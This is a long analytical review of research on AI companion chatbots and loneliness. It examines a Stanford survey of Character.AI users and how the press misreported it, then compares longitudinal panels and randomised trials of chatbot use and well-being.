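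The researchers went further in their conclusion, suggesting that confiding in a chatbot may keep some of its benefits for people with strong human networks but can make people with little support more vulnerable. Testing this would require a regression with an interaction term between self-disclosure and network size. Their table on networks includes interactions of network size only with intensity and with companionship use.

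Isolated people are more likely to use chatbots for company, and people who use chatbots for company are less happy. These two findings may have led to the claim that companionship use is worst for isolated people, but neither shows that.

The online education company DeepLearning.AI covered the preprint well before the journal article appeared. Its account, *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, linked lower well-being to chatting often, sharing personal information and going without human support. The subtitle also linked heavy use to lower well-being, although more intense users in the full survey were happier.

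By the final version, in May 2026, the researchers had removed the claim from the abstract. They now named only intensity and disclosure as conditions that strengthened the association, and only for people who reported companionship as their main purpose. In the discussion, they wrote that they had found no evidence that companion chatbots offset the lower well-being associated with limited support. They also replaced the misleading heading about intense companionship use with one that accurately describes a wider gap between companionship users and others at high intensity.

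One trace of the old claim remains in the last sentence of the final abstract, where the researchers write that the link between AI companionship and well-being depends partly on "users' offline social environments". They found that network size altered the association for intensity, but found no such dependence for companionship use, so a reader could still come away with that claim.

The article in *Nature Human Behaviour* probably follows this revised wording. El Cronista, summarising the published study, reported that intensity and disclosure strengthened the association, and Jenny.gr gave the final version's figures of 237 donors and 464,687 messages.

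### Stanford's announcement

The claim reappeared when Stanford HAI announced the study on 4 August 2026, about three months after the revision. Stanford HAI wrote that intense chatbot use among people with smaller networks was correlated with poor well-being, most strongly when companionship was their main reason for using chatbots.

The announcement gives the number of chat donors as 244, the figure from the paper's first version, instead of 237, so its writer seems to have worked at least partly from that version. It also describes the donated transcripts as complete, though donors chose which conversations to share.

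The sentence about small networks combines two separate regressions, and neither supports it. Isolated people who were heavily involved with chatbots reported higher well-being than isolated people who were lightly involved, and intensity made almost no difference to companionship users' well-being. The researchers did not report a test that combined intensity, companionship use and network size.

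Intense use doesn't look like the problem even on a more charitable reading, in which the comparison is with well-connected people. Among heavily involved users, those with few confidants do score lower than those with many, but this gap is wider among lightly involved users.

Below the headline, Stanford HAI said more simply that users with limited networks who seek emotional support from AI companions "experience lower well-being". This is accurate as a description, since isolated people who turn to chatbots for company are unhappy on average, and a doctor or relative would have reason to check on them. But most of their shortfall in well-being is associated with having few confidants, and equally isolated people who use chatbots for stories or out of curiosity share that part of it.

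### Feeling lonelier "after" a chat

Several of Stanford's phrases describe a change in people, which a single survey can't detect. The first two in the table are from the announcement, and the third is from a short summary that Stanford University added when it republished the text on its news site.

| Wording | Evidence it would need | What the survey has |
|---|---|---|
| Opening up "made some people feel not better but worse" | The same people's well-being before and after they confided in a chatbot | Comfort with confiding and well-being, each measured once |
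| In many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI" | Loneliness with a chatbot compared with loneliness without one | One statement about feeling lonely, which makes up a sixth of the well-being score |
| Users with limited networks "felt more lonely after" seeking support | Loneliness before and after, among isolated users | One answer per person, with no earlier answer to compare it with |

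The second phrase is from Diyi Yang, who led the research. The researchers had some evidence about change because they asked participants how chatbots had influenced them. Some described social withdrawal and emotional dependence, but many reported benefits, including reduced loneliness. These answers may fit Yang's remark for some users, but they hardly show that users usually became lonelier.

Stanford HAI was more careful elsewhere. It used "may" in the headline, described the main results as correlations, and presented the explanations as things the researchers "suspect". But the causal phrases are in the opening paragraph and the most quotable remark, where journalists were most likely to pick them up.

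The comparison of chatbots to food was repeated most widely. The announcement quotes Yutong Zhang using the phrase "social snack". "Junk food" appears outside the quotation marks and again in a subheading, so it may be the announcement writer's addition. It is also a stronger comparison, because a snack does little lasting good, while junk food harms people who live on it and spoils their appetite for proper meals. Calling chatbots junk food implies that they replace time with other people, which the survey did not measure.

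Even the milder version describes a sequence, with relief first and the old need returning later. The survey is compatible with that sequence, but people who already feel a need for company may also use chatbots more. A link between that need and chatbot use therefore doesn't show that chatbots caused the need.

Zhang later said in Jenny.gr that AI may not cause people's problems but may not make them happier either. This fits the evidence much better, because Zhang leaves open whether unhappiness came first and claims only that there is no sign of a benefit.

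### August: the United States, China and Spain

PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) appeared on the same day as the announcement and closely followed its content. It included Yang's remark and the sentence about intense use among people with small networks, and it attributed both the snack and junk food comparisons to the researchers. It also reported that Stanford had analysed conversations from more than 1,000 users, although that was roughly the number who answered the survey. Its headline did make clear that the study was about adults.

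A day later, the Chinese portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix) made much bolder claims. Its article *千万别随便跟AI掏心窝子，斯坦福研究揭露了一个扎心真相* (2026), whose title warns readers not to pour their hearts out to AI, turned Yang's remark into a statement that people often feel lonelier after chatting. The article also said that people with fewer friends chat more often and end up less happy, and that this effect doubles when they are looking for company. In the survey, network size had almost no association with intensity of use, and the study reported no such doubling.

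*AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026), in the health-technology publication ICT&health, was more measured. It described the relationship between AI companionship and well-being as nuanced, but suggested that chatbots may reinforce loneliness, particularly for people with limited social networks.

El Español's account on 10 August was better than most in some respects and worse in another. It stated clearly that the researchers had found a correlation and had not shown that chatbots cause loneliness. It credited Zhang with the snack comparison and presented the ultra-processed food comparison as its own extension. It also reported that intensive use by itself was not associated with lower well-being. But it then claimed that the correlation between intense use as a substitute for company and low well-being is stronger the fewer people someone has to confide in.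 This is the most explicit version of the old claim, and no regression in the study supports it.

El Español also stated as fact that vulnerable people seek out chatbots because they already feel isolated. This is plausible, but the survey can't show whether loneliness leads people to chatbots or chatbots make people lonely.

PhillyVoice, 凤凰网 and El Español all repeated Stanford HAI's statement that more than 80% of the donated chats were about emotional or social support. The figure is probably a share of donors, not of chats. The confusion started in the preprint, and the journalists could not have spotted it from the announcement.

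El Español also inferred from the 80% that many users arrive out of curiosity or for entertainment and then become attached, since only 12% of participants named companionship as their main purpose. Jenny.gr later reported similarly that conversations had gradually turned into relationships. This may well happen to some people, but the researchers labelled each session once and did not report tracking how individual users' chats changed. Someone who picks "entertainment" and also calls a character a friend may have had both motives from the first day.

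### September: Greece, Argentina and a blog

Jenny.gr published its story on 13 September. It was probably adapted from an American article, since it quotes Samantha Hill, a psychotherapist in New Jersey, at length on why friction and disagreement help people grow. This story described the survey more accurately than any other account. It reported that people with smaller social circles were more likely to use chatbots mainly for company, and that they were more often lonely and less satisfied with their lives. It did not claim that chatbots hurt them more than they hurt other people. The headline was less careful, saying that using AI for companionship has consequences for mental health.

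The next two articles were less accurate. The Greek site Gazzetta ran the opening paragraphs of Jenny.gr's story under the same headline, with a link to the rest. The excerpt left out Zhang's remark about causes. Madata.gr then published a longer article that credited Gazzetta. The earlier stories had described people with small circles as lonelier and less satisfied, but Madata.gr said this only of those who also used chatbots for company. It added that the research had highlighted a lack of limits on AI use and dependence on chatbots. The survey had questions about attachment and routine, but none about whether people set limits.

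El Cronista, an Argentine daily, covered the study in its Colombian edition by late September. Its article doesn't mention Hill or include Zhang's remark, and it explains the findings in much the same order as Stanford HAI did, so it probably doesn't share a source with the Greek stories. In a subheading, it asked whether AI causes loneliness, and it answered that the results don't support that conclusion. However, it also repeated the incorrect claim that intense use went with lower well-being among people with small networks. El Español likewise got the warning about causation right and the claim about isolated people wrong. A journalist could add the warning out of ordinary caution, but would have had to read the regression tables to catch the error.

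*Social Junk Food* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post of 14 September, made the strongest version of the claim. According to the post, the users who confided most freely had the lowest well-being of anyone in the study, and the effect was "sharpest" among people with the fewest others to talk to. The first claim exaggerates a real result. Among people who named companionship as their main purpose, those most comfortable confiding had clearly lower well-being, but the models predict still lower scores for people with few confidants who hardly use chatbots. The second claim depends on the combination of disclosure and network size, which the researchers' table on networks does not include.

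### An incident record and a law firm

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI and sorts them into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it might occur. The OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* classifies the study as an incident. The reason it gives is that chatbot use "has directly led to psychological harm" and that the study's data are evidence of this harm.

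According to the label on the page, a language model wrote that explanation, and readers should not treat the contents as the OECD's official view. The classification is still wrong, because an incident requires harm that an AI system caused, and the researchers say they could not establish cause. "Hazard" would also fit a survey poorly, but it would have left the question of cause open. Anyone who counts the monitor's incidents to see how often AI harms people will now include this study.

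Gibbs Mura, a law firm in Oakland, California, headed its account *Stanford Study finds AI Companions may Exacerbate Loneliness in Children and Teens* (2026), but the youngest participants were 18. In the discussion section of the first preprint, the researchers had raised the concern that children and teenagers, among others, might be more susceptible to emotional bonds with chatbots, but they had no data on this.

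The article is more accurate than its headline. It doesn't claim that the participants were minors, and it acknowledges that the research does not mean every chatbot interaction causes harm. But it repeats Stanford University's line about users feeling lonelier after seeking support, then discusses why "kids" feel more alone, and ends by inviting parents to contact the firm about possible lawsuits. Chatbots may be worse for teenagers than for adults, and some of the families who are suing describe terrible harm, but a survey of adults can't help settle either question.

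## Studies that followed users over time

The researchers in the August study questioned each participant once, so they couldn't tell whether companionship use or low well-being came first. Questioning the same people again can help. For example, two women might both score 4.5 on well-being in January, when only one of them talks to a chatbot every evening. If that woman scores 4.0 a year later and the other still scores 4.5, their initial well-being can't explain the gap, because it was the same.

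A regression makes this comparison for a whole sample by including the earlier score:

later well-being = a × earlier well-being + b × earlier chatbot use + other factors

Here *b* is the difference in later well-being between people who started out equally happy but used chatbots differently. It doesn't prove that chatbot use caused the difference. An illness that is just beginning might lead someone to a chatbot in January, before it affects their well-being score, and make them miserable by December. The comparison is much weaker if researchers use *later* chatbot use instead of earlier use, because anything that happens during the year, such as losing a job, can then change both chatbot use and well-being.

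### The Stanford team's follow-up

Zhang and colleagues released their follow-up in September 2026. They had surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users between September 2024 and September 2025, and about a year later offered them $10 to take part again. Of these, 439 returned, including 108 who had stopped using the platform. The researchers repeated their questions on well-being, intensity, companionship and disclosure, and added one about time spent with other people in person.

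The researchers don't say whether the 1,182 people include the 1,131 in the August study, but the published percentages make it almost certain that they do. The table converts the figures for time on Character.AI into numbers of people. The figures for the smaller sample come from the August study's preprint.

| Time on Character.AI | August study | Follow-up's first wave | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
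| One to three months | 179 | 186 | 7 |
| Three months to a year | 388 | 411 | 23 |
| More than a year | 564 | 585 | 21 |
| Total | 1,131 | 1,182 | 51 |

The differences are what one would expect if the researchers had kept everyone from the August study and added 51 people. Comparing gender and relationship status gives similar results. The dates are also consistent with this, since the August data end in January 2025 and recruitment for the follow-up continued until September. The follow-up is therefore not an independent check on the August findings, because its first wave includes the same participants, along with any who answered carelessly or had never really used Character.AI.

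### Do people drift into companionship?

People who were heavily involved with chatbots at the start tended to stay that way. They also used chatbots more for companionship a year later (standardised coefficient 0.32) and were more comfortable disclosing to them (0.28), even after the researchers controlled for earlier companionship use and disclosure.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that different kinds of engagement reinforce one another, and that people who didn't come for company may end up seeking it. The 0.32 is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the first survey let users choose only one purpose, while the second had them rate each purpose separately. Someone who already enjoyed a character's company in 2024 but ticked "entertainment" would look like a new companionship user in 2025.

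This problem doesn't affect participants' descriptions of their relationship with chatbots, because the researchers asked for them the same way both times. The next table shows how strongly earlier intensity predicted each later measure, for everyone who returned and for those who still used chatbots.

| Later measure | All 439 | 331 continuing users |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | 0.43 | 0.52 |
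| Companionship, rated by participants | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Companionship, from descriptions | 0.20 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Self-disclosure | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Some of the association in the middle column arises because less intense users were more likely to quit, and the researchers gave the 108 people who quit a score of zero on every later measure. Users one standard deviation higher in intensity had nearly twice the odds of continuing. Among those who continued, there is no clear sign that intense use led people to start describing chatbots as companions.

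The number of continuing users who described a chatbot in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217, or from 52% to 66%. This gives some support to the idea, common in press coverage of the August study, that people arrive for fun and become attached. But the share whose answers fell into the "supportive companion" group rose only slightly, from 40.2% to 42.3%. More people also gave descriptions that fitted several categories, so part of the rise in companionship descriptions may reflect longer or more varied answers. The classifying model's instructions count "roleplay partner" as both entertainment and companionship, so a user who only became more interested in roleplay could add to the companionship total.

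### Earlier use and later well-being

Earlier chatbot use had no significant direct link to later well-being. The coefficient for intensity was −0.03 (interval −0.13 to 0.06), and those for companionship and disclosure were almost the same. A person's well-being a year before was by far the best predictor of their later well-being (about 0.75).

The researchers did find *indirect* links, or associations that run through a third variable. This is also called mediation. For example, people with long commutes might be less happy because they sleep less. Researchers estimate this indirect link by multiplying the association between commuting and sleep by the association between sleep and happiness. The direct link is the association between commuting and happiness that remains after accounting for sleep.

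In the follow-up, the third variable was later chatbot use. People one standard deviation higher in intensity at the start were 0.42 standard deviations higher a year on, and each standard deviation of later intensity went with well-being 0.08 standard deviations lower:

indirect link = 0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

The corresponding figure was −0.02 for both companionship descriptions and disclosure. It was −0.01 and not significant for companionship as the main purpose, the measure behind the August study's headline result. The three significant results had p-values between 0.025 and 0.048, so none meets the 0.0125 threshold that a strict correction for four tests would require.

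These associations are also tiny. Judging from the published figures for each statement, well-being scores at the follow-up had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so −0.03 is about 0.04 points on the seven-point scale. The average score would fall by that much if one person in four answered one point lower on one of the six statements. However, the interval for the direct link is also compatible with a larger effect, good or bad.

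An imperfect measure of earlier well-being could produce something this small by itself. Controlling for a person's earlier score removes most of the difference in how happy people were to begin with, but not all of it, because the score contains some error. If chatbots had no effect at all, the leftover association would be roughly:

spurious link ≈ 0.86 × r × (1 − 0.88) / (1 − r²)

Here *r* is the correlation between later chatbot use and the earlier well-being score, 0.88 is the reliability of that score, and 0.86 is the persistence of well-being after allowing for measurement error. If *r* were −0.2, the spurious link would be −0.02, which would account for about a quarter of the −0.08 for intensity.

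#### The timing problem

The more serious problem is that only one part of the indirect link, the 0.42, relates answers given a year apart. The other part, the −0.08, relates two answers from the same survey, and it could arise because people who had a bad year turned to chatbots more. Zhang and colleagues had the data to check whether low well-being in the first survey predicted heavier use in the second, but their models of later use include earlier well-being only in the correction for dropout.

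The researchers tried to test whether timing mattered by simulating each person's chatbot use at moments between the two surveys. They mixed the earlier and later scores in different proportions and added random noise. The association with later well-being stayed negative throughout, which they take as a sign that the result is robust, but the simulated scores contain no new information about what people did during the year. The association also weakened as the mixture moved towards the earlier score, so well-being in the second survey was more closely linked to chatbot use in that survey than to earlier use. This pattern fits poorly with the claim that use *leads to* lower well-being, although a short-lived effect would also produce it.

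Adding the 108 people who quit, with a score of zero, makes the negative slope for intensity shallower, at −0.08 compared with −0.12 among continuing users. If giving up chatbots made people happier, the slope should become steeper. The difference is within the margin of error, and people may quit at a bad time in their lives, but there is no sign that the quitters recovered.

### Does chatbot use replace time with people?

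The researchers tested the displacement hypothesis by asking participants in the follow-up how much time they had spent with other people in person each day during the past week. The answer options ranged from less than 10 minutes to more than 3 hours.

People who were more involved with chatbots reported spending less time with others, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The next table gives the researchers' coefficients. Its last column shows the indirect link divided by the sum of the direct and indirect links, calculated from unrounded products.

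| Chatbot measure | Link to in-person time | In-person time's link to well-being | Indirect link | Direct link that remains | Share through in-person time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 28% |
| Companionship descriptions | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 30% |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 31% |

All three indirect links are clearly different from zero (p = 0.004 or lower), so the evidence for them is stronger than for the links through continued use. However, they don't support the abstract's statement that the lower well-being was "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction", because only about 30% of the association runs through in-person time. The researchers seem to have based that statement on the direct link losing significance once they included in-person time. For intensity, though, the direct link only shrank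 from −0.08 to −0.06. Among the 331 continuing users, the direct link for intensity was −0.11 and still significant, and in-person time accounted for only about a sixth of the total.

In the researchers' model, chatbot use reduces in-person time, which then reduces well-being. They had to assume this order because they measured all three in the same survey. A man who becomes depressed may stop seeing his friends and fill his evenings with a chatbot, and he would give the same three answers as someone whose chatbot use came first, so the regressions can't show which happened. An experiment can, by changing chatbot use first and measuring contact afterwards, as Zhao and colleagues did when they had people stop using ChatGPT.

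Displacement also implies that in-person time has changed, and the researchers have no earlier measure of it to compare with. A heavy chatbot user who has always spent most days alone counts as evidence for displacement, even if they see as many people as before. One more question in the first survey, about in-person time, would have let the researchers test whether heavy users later lost contact with people.

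The question about in-person time covers colleagues and classmates as well as friends and family. A woman who starts working from home may lose six hours of company a day without seeing her friends any less. If she also gets bored and lonely, she may chat more with characters and report lower well-being. The models control for age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform, but not for employment.

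Even if the researchers have the order right, the difference in contact is modest. The questions about in-person time and chatbot time had the same six answers. If in-person time varies about as much between people as chatbot time does, one standard deviation more intensity goes with about a quarter of a step less contact, or roughly 15 minutes a day around the middle of the scale. Being male had a slightly stronger association with low in-person time (−0.22) than intensity did.

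Zhang and colleagues also raise the possibility that displacement harms people who may never have used a chatbot, which surveys of users would miss. If a man talks to a character instead of visiting his sister, she loses company too. The total harm could therefore be larger than the harm to users themselves. This is a good reason to study friends and relatives, but only if chatbots do replace time spent with other people.

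### Who came back

The study lost 63% of its participants, but few of them seem to have refused to return. Nearly 60% of the original group, about 704 people, were no longer active on Prolific, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Of the remaining 478 or so, 439 returned, about 92%.

The people who returned were still quite different from those who didn't. They had completed more tasks on Prolific, were more often single, and had started with lower well-being and lower interaction intensity. They closely resembled the people who donated their chats in the August study.

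| | Whole first wave | Returned after a year | August chat donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 30.2 | 28.7 | 28.0 |
| Single | 40.6% | 51.9% | 52.7% |
| Non-binary | 5.2% | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| Average well-being | 4.79 | 4.40 (at follow-up) | 4.36 |

Most of the drop in average well-being from 4.79 to 4.40 appears to come from happier participants leaving the study, not from a year of declining well-being among Character.AI users. A rough calculation from the published dropout model suggests that their departure explains about 0.26 of the 0.39 points, and probably more, since the people who returned also had other characteristics associated with lower well-being.

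The resemblance to the donors fits the suspicion that many of the other participants in the August survey were not genuine or careful respondents. Some of those accounts may have disappeared because their owners lost interest or because Prolific closed them. Average agreement with "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots" fell from 4.03 to 2.84, the largest fall on the intensity scale. A fall would be expected if people who agreed with everything had left, but bad publicity about Character.AI could also have made users less proud.

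Among participants who returned, more intense later use was associated with slightly lower well-being after controlling for earlier well-being, whereas the August survey had found that more intense users were happier. Participants who donated their chats also showed no positive association.

The researchers corrected for dropout with a Heckman model, as they had for chat donation. The dropout model is better because it includes the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific. A Heckman model needs a variable like this, which strongly predicts who returns but has no obvious direct effect on well-being. The correction made little difference to the well-being results.

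It is less convincing for in-person time. The correction term was significant there (0.18), meaning that people who returned despite a low predicted chance of doing so spent more time with others in person. Unmeasured differences between the people who returned and those who dropped out could explain this. A simpler explanation is that people who do hundreds of online surveys spend more of the day alone at a computer. In that case, the number of completed tasks is related to in-person time regardless of who returned, and the correction could add some bias as well as remove some.

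### A year in four countries

A separate panel gives better evidence about whether loneliness or the use of AI for companionship comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults four times over twelve months. According to PsyPost, 2,149 people answered at least one survey. Half were in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia, and their average age was 40. Fewer than half (979) completed all four surveys, and another 466 completed three.

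Folk and Dunn asked participants, who were not recruited from a particular app, how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. Social purposes included regular social conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions, so someone who asked ChatGPT whether to accept a job in another city would count. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants reported some social use, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year.

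The researchers measured loneliness in two ways. One question asked how emotionally isolated people had felt over the same four months, and a broader measure covered their overall sense of social connection. The results differed:

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use four months later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
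| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

The finding in the middle column is more secure because both measures agree. People who feel lonely or disconnected later use chatbots more for social purposes. So at least part of the August study's well-being gap probably existed before people turned to chatbots for company, though Folk and Dunn studied a broader population and a broader kind of use.

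The last column is harder to interpret. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests an explanation: social connection is a fairly stable part of how people see themselves, while feelings of isolation come and go. A person might feel more alone after a few months of confiding in a chatbot and still think they have good friends. This explanation is plausible, but it is also hard for researchers to find what affects a score that hardly changes in four months.

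Chance is another possible explanation. The analyses were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to a single test in advance, and luck is more likely to produce a result on one of two measures than on both. The same pair of results would also appear if the effect on passing feelings were small and the effect on social connection even smaller.

The researchers also considered whether upheavals in people's lives could explain both loneliness and chatbot use. They asked about events such as moving house, breaking up, starting a relationship and becoming a parent. Breakups were followed by lower social connection, but none of the events was followed by more social use of chatbots, which counts against breakups as a hidden cause of both. PsyPost's list of events doesn't include job loss, bereavement or illness, which may matter more.

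#### A loop, but probably not a spiral

Folk told 404 Media, for its article *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, that the effects for emotional isolation were small and of similar size in both directions. He said they suggested a negative feedback loop but cautioned against calling it a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could explain both effects.

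The small size of the effects is another reason to avoid that word. Suppose that a one-standard-deviation increase in chatbot use raises isolation by 0.1 standard deviations four months later, and that isolation affects use equally strongly. After another four months, the extra isolation would add only 0.01 standard deviations of chatbot use (0.1 × 0.1), so the loop would fade almost immediately. It could do more harm if each increase in loneliness lasted for years and new ones added to it, but a twelve-month study can't show that.

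The loop may also be much stronger for some people than it is on average. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that researchers still don't know whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people. The August survey was too imprecise to answer this for people with few confidants, and neither panel has answered it.

Folk suggested to 404 Media that people may talk to AI instead of a person whose company would have been more rewarding, which is the displacement hypothesis. The results are compatible with it, but Folk and Dunn measured how isolated or connected people felt. A chatbot could make someone feel more isolated without reducing their time with friends, for instance by reminding them that they have nobody else to tell.

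### Studies with different users

Supportive chatbots might also affect loneliness in two opposite ways. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a study with three surveys over a short period, sets out a model with both effects. Reassurance from a chatbot may make a student less lonely, but getting used to such undemanding conversation may make talking to people more uncomfortable, and that discomfort may increase loneliness later. If both effects were equally strong, they would cancel out, and a researcher who measured only the overall association would find nothing.

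*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study that followed 291 older adults who lived alone and had AI smart speakers. Frequent use was associated with reduced loneliness after two months, and depression fell among both frequent and occasional users.

Two months is a short time, and older people who were starting to feel better may have had more energy to talk to the speaker. A smart speaker that answers questions and plays music is also unlike a character who acts as a boyfriend. But people who live alone and seldom have visitors have less human contact for a machine to replace, so the result may reflect a real difference between users and not just a conflict between studies. The small negative associations among Character.AI users, most of them in their twenties and thirties, may therefore not apply to older people who live alone.

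## Experiments that assign or withdraw chatbots

Panel studies can't rule out causes that the researchers didn't measure, but random assignment can. If a coin toss decides who gets a chatbot, people who are depressed, bereaved or painfully shy are equally likely to end up in either group, whether or not anybody asked about these things. Exams, holidays and bad news during the study affect both groups too. The average effect of the chatbot is then a subtraction:

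effect = change in the chatbot group − change in the comparison group

Experiments are less realistic, however. Researchers can seldom hold people to an assignment for more than a few weeks, while half the participants in the August study had used Character.AI for more than a year. People assigned a chatbot at random also have less reason to care about it than people who sought company and chose a character. Most experiments so far have recruited ordinary adults or students, many of whom were not looking for a companion.

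Such experiments are also fairly rare. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, found fewer randomised trials of companion chatbots than of therapeutic ones, which deliver structured exercises for problems such as depression. More of the evidence on companions was observational or came from interviews.

### Relief right after a chat

The main experimental evidence in favour of companions comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a working paper that the *Journal of Consumer Research* published in 2026. They scored loneliness on a 100-point scale, using three statements such as "I feel left out". In one experiment, people recruited online spent 15 minutes on one of five activities:

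| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Chatting with a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with a chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |

The researchers conclude that the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a person did and more than YouTube did, though the evidence for the YouTube comparison is weak. The drop in loneliness was significant in the chatbot group and narrowly missed significance in the YouTube group, but that doesn't make the difference between the two groups significant. Judging from the published test statistics, that difference is 3.7 points, with a margin of error of nearly 5. The margin for the comparison with a person is wider, at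 6 or 7 points either way. The chatbot clearly did better than doing nothing, partly because sitting alone for 15 minutes made people lonelier.

The assignment wasn't fully random either. If no human partner turned up within a minute, the participant was paired with the chatbot posing as a person. The researchers analysed only the 37% of that group who believed the chatbot was human.

A later experiment by De Freitas and colleagues is much more convincing. They had 1,381 people chat for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots built on GPT-4. One was a caring companion called Jessie, another was a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, and the third could only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and rose by 0.5 with the limited chatbot. Jessie thus reduced loneliness by 9.2 points relative to the limited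 chatbot, or half a standard deviation. Most of this difference seems to come from Jessie, because people who used the limited chatbot ended up hardly lonelier than they began, even though its refusal of most requests could have annoyed them.

Participants scored Jessie 71 out of 100 for how well it had listened to and understood them, compared with 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot. The researchers argue that feeling heard explains most of the relief. That is plausible, but they randomised only which chatbot participants used, and people whose mood had just improved may have given higher ratings.

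Asking about loneliness before and after a chat could also hint at the answer the researchers want. In another experiment, they asked 713 people only afterwards, and those who had talked to the companion still scored 11 points lower on loneliness than those who had used the limited chatbot.

#### How long the relief lasts

The same team ran a week-long experiment to see whether the relief lasts. One group chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes a day, while a control group only answered the loneliness questions. The analysis covers the 314 people in the chatbot group and 362 in the control group who completed all seven days.

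In the chatbot group, loneliness averaged 36.6 before the daily chat and 30.7 after it. The control group averaged about 36, judging from the published model. So chatbot users were about 5 points less lonely than the control group just after a chat, but no less lonely just before one. This comparison is rough because both averages include the first day, when nobody had chatted yet. Still, it suggests most of the relief had worn off by the next day.

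Loneliness also fell over the week, by about 1.4 points a day in the control group and at a similar rate in the chatbot group's after-chat scores. The researchers suggest that people may have experienced the daily questions themselves as caring. The difference between the groups did not grow during the week, which it would have done if the benefit of chatting had built up from day to day.

More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), perhaps because those who disliked Jessie had less reason to stay. The results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

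### Weeks with an assigned chatbot

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which includes belonging and satisfaction with relationships.

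The trial had 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, which gave it a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The well-being gap in the August study was smaller, at about 0.37. A companion could therefore have helped or harmed these people by a meaningful amount without the researchers detecting it.

The groups did differ in how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". On a scale from 1 to 5, the Replika group averaged 1.95 after one week and the word-game group 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks but not significant at the end. Perhaps Replika made people more interested in company, or left them wanting company it couldn't provide. The researchers made 18 comparisons between the groups, on five measures at up to four points in time, so chance alone would produce about one significant difference on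 average.

Within the Replika group, people who had a stronger desire for company at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more humanlike tended to report larger effects on their relationships with people (0.52). Guingrich and Graziano say this may be "cause for concern", although these participants mostly reported changes for the better. Seeing Replika as humanlike was not associated with scores on the social health scale. Participants were not assigned to see it that way, so these correlations do not establish cause.

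The trial also offers little evidence that companions are addictive for everyone. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot four weeks after the trial ended.

#### A four-week trial with ChatGPT

In 2025, another team randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice for four weeks. The team also assigned them personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

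Everyone in this trial had a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. It tested whether the voice and the topic matter, and neither made a clear difference over four weeks.

People who used ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of use, but participants largely decided the amount, so this correlation doesn't establish that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. The associations in the August survey have the same weakness.

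#### Warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year.

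The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth with a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers added to a language model's internal activity as it generates text. Adding the pattern produced replies with jokes, claims of feelings and interest in the user's life, while subtracting it made the replies cold and formal. The researchers produced five versions of the same model by changing the pattern's strength. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK politics.

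Warm versions made people feel slightly better right after a conversation than cold ones did, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had made no difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05) and little or none to social health, which covered loneliness and social ties (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10).

These intervals rule out an effect close to the size of the August well-being gap. However, they estimate the difference between warm and cold chatbots, so any harm or benefit that both kinds share would cancel out.

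People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06). Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotional group did no worse than these people, while the politics group did better. This suggests that talking about feelings with a chatbot neither helped nor harmed emotional health. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single conversation, and it isn't obvious why discussing politics with a chatbot would improve emotional health.

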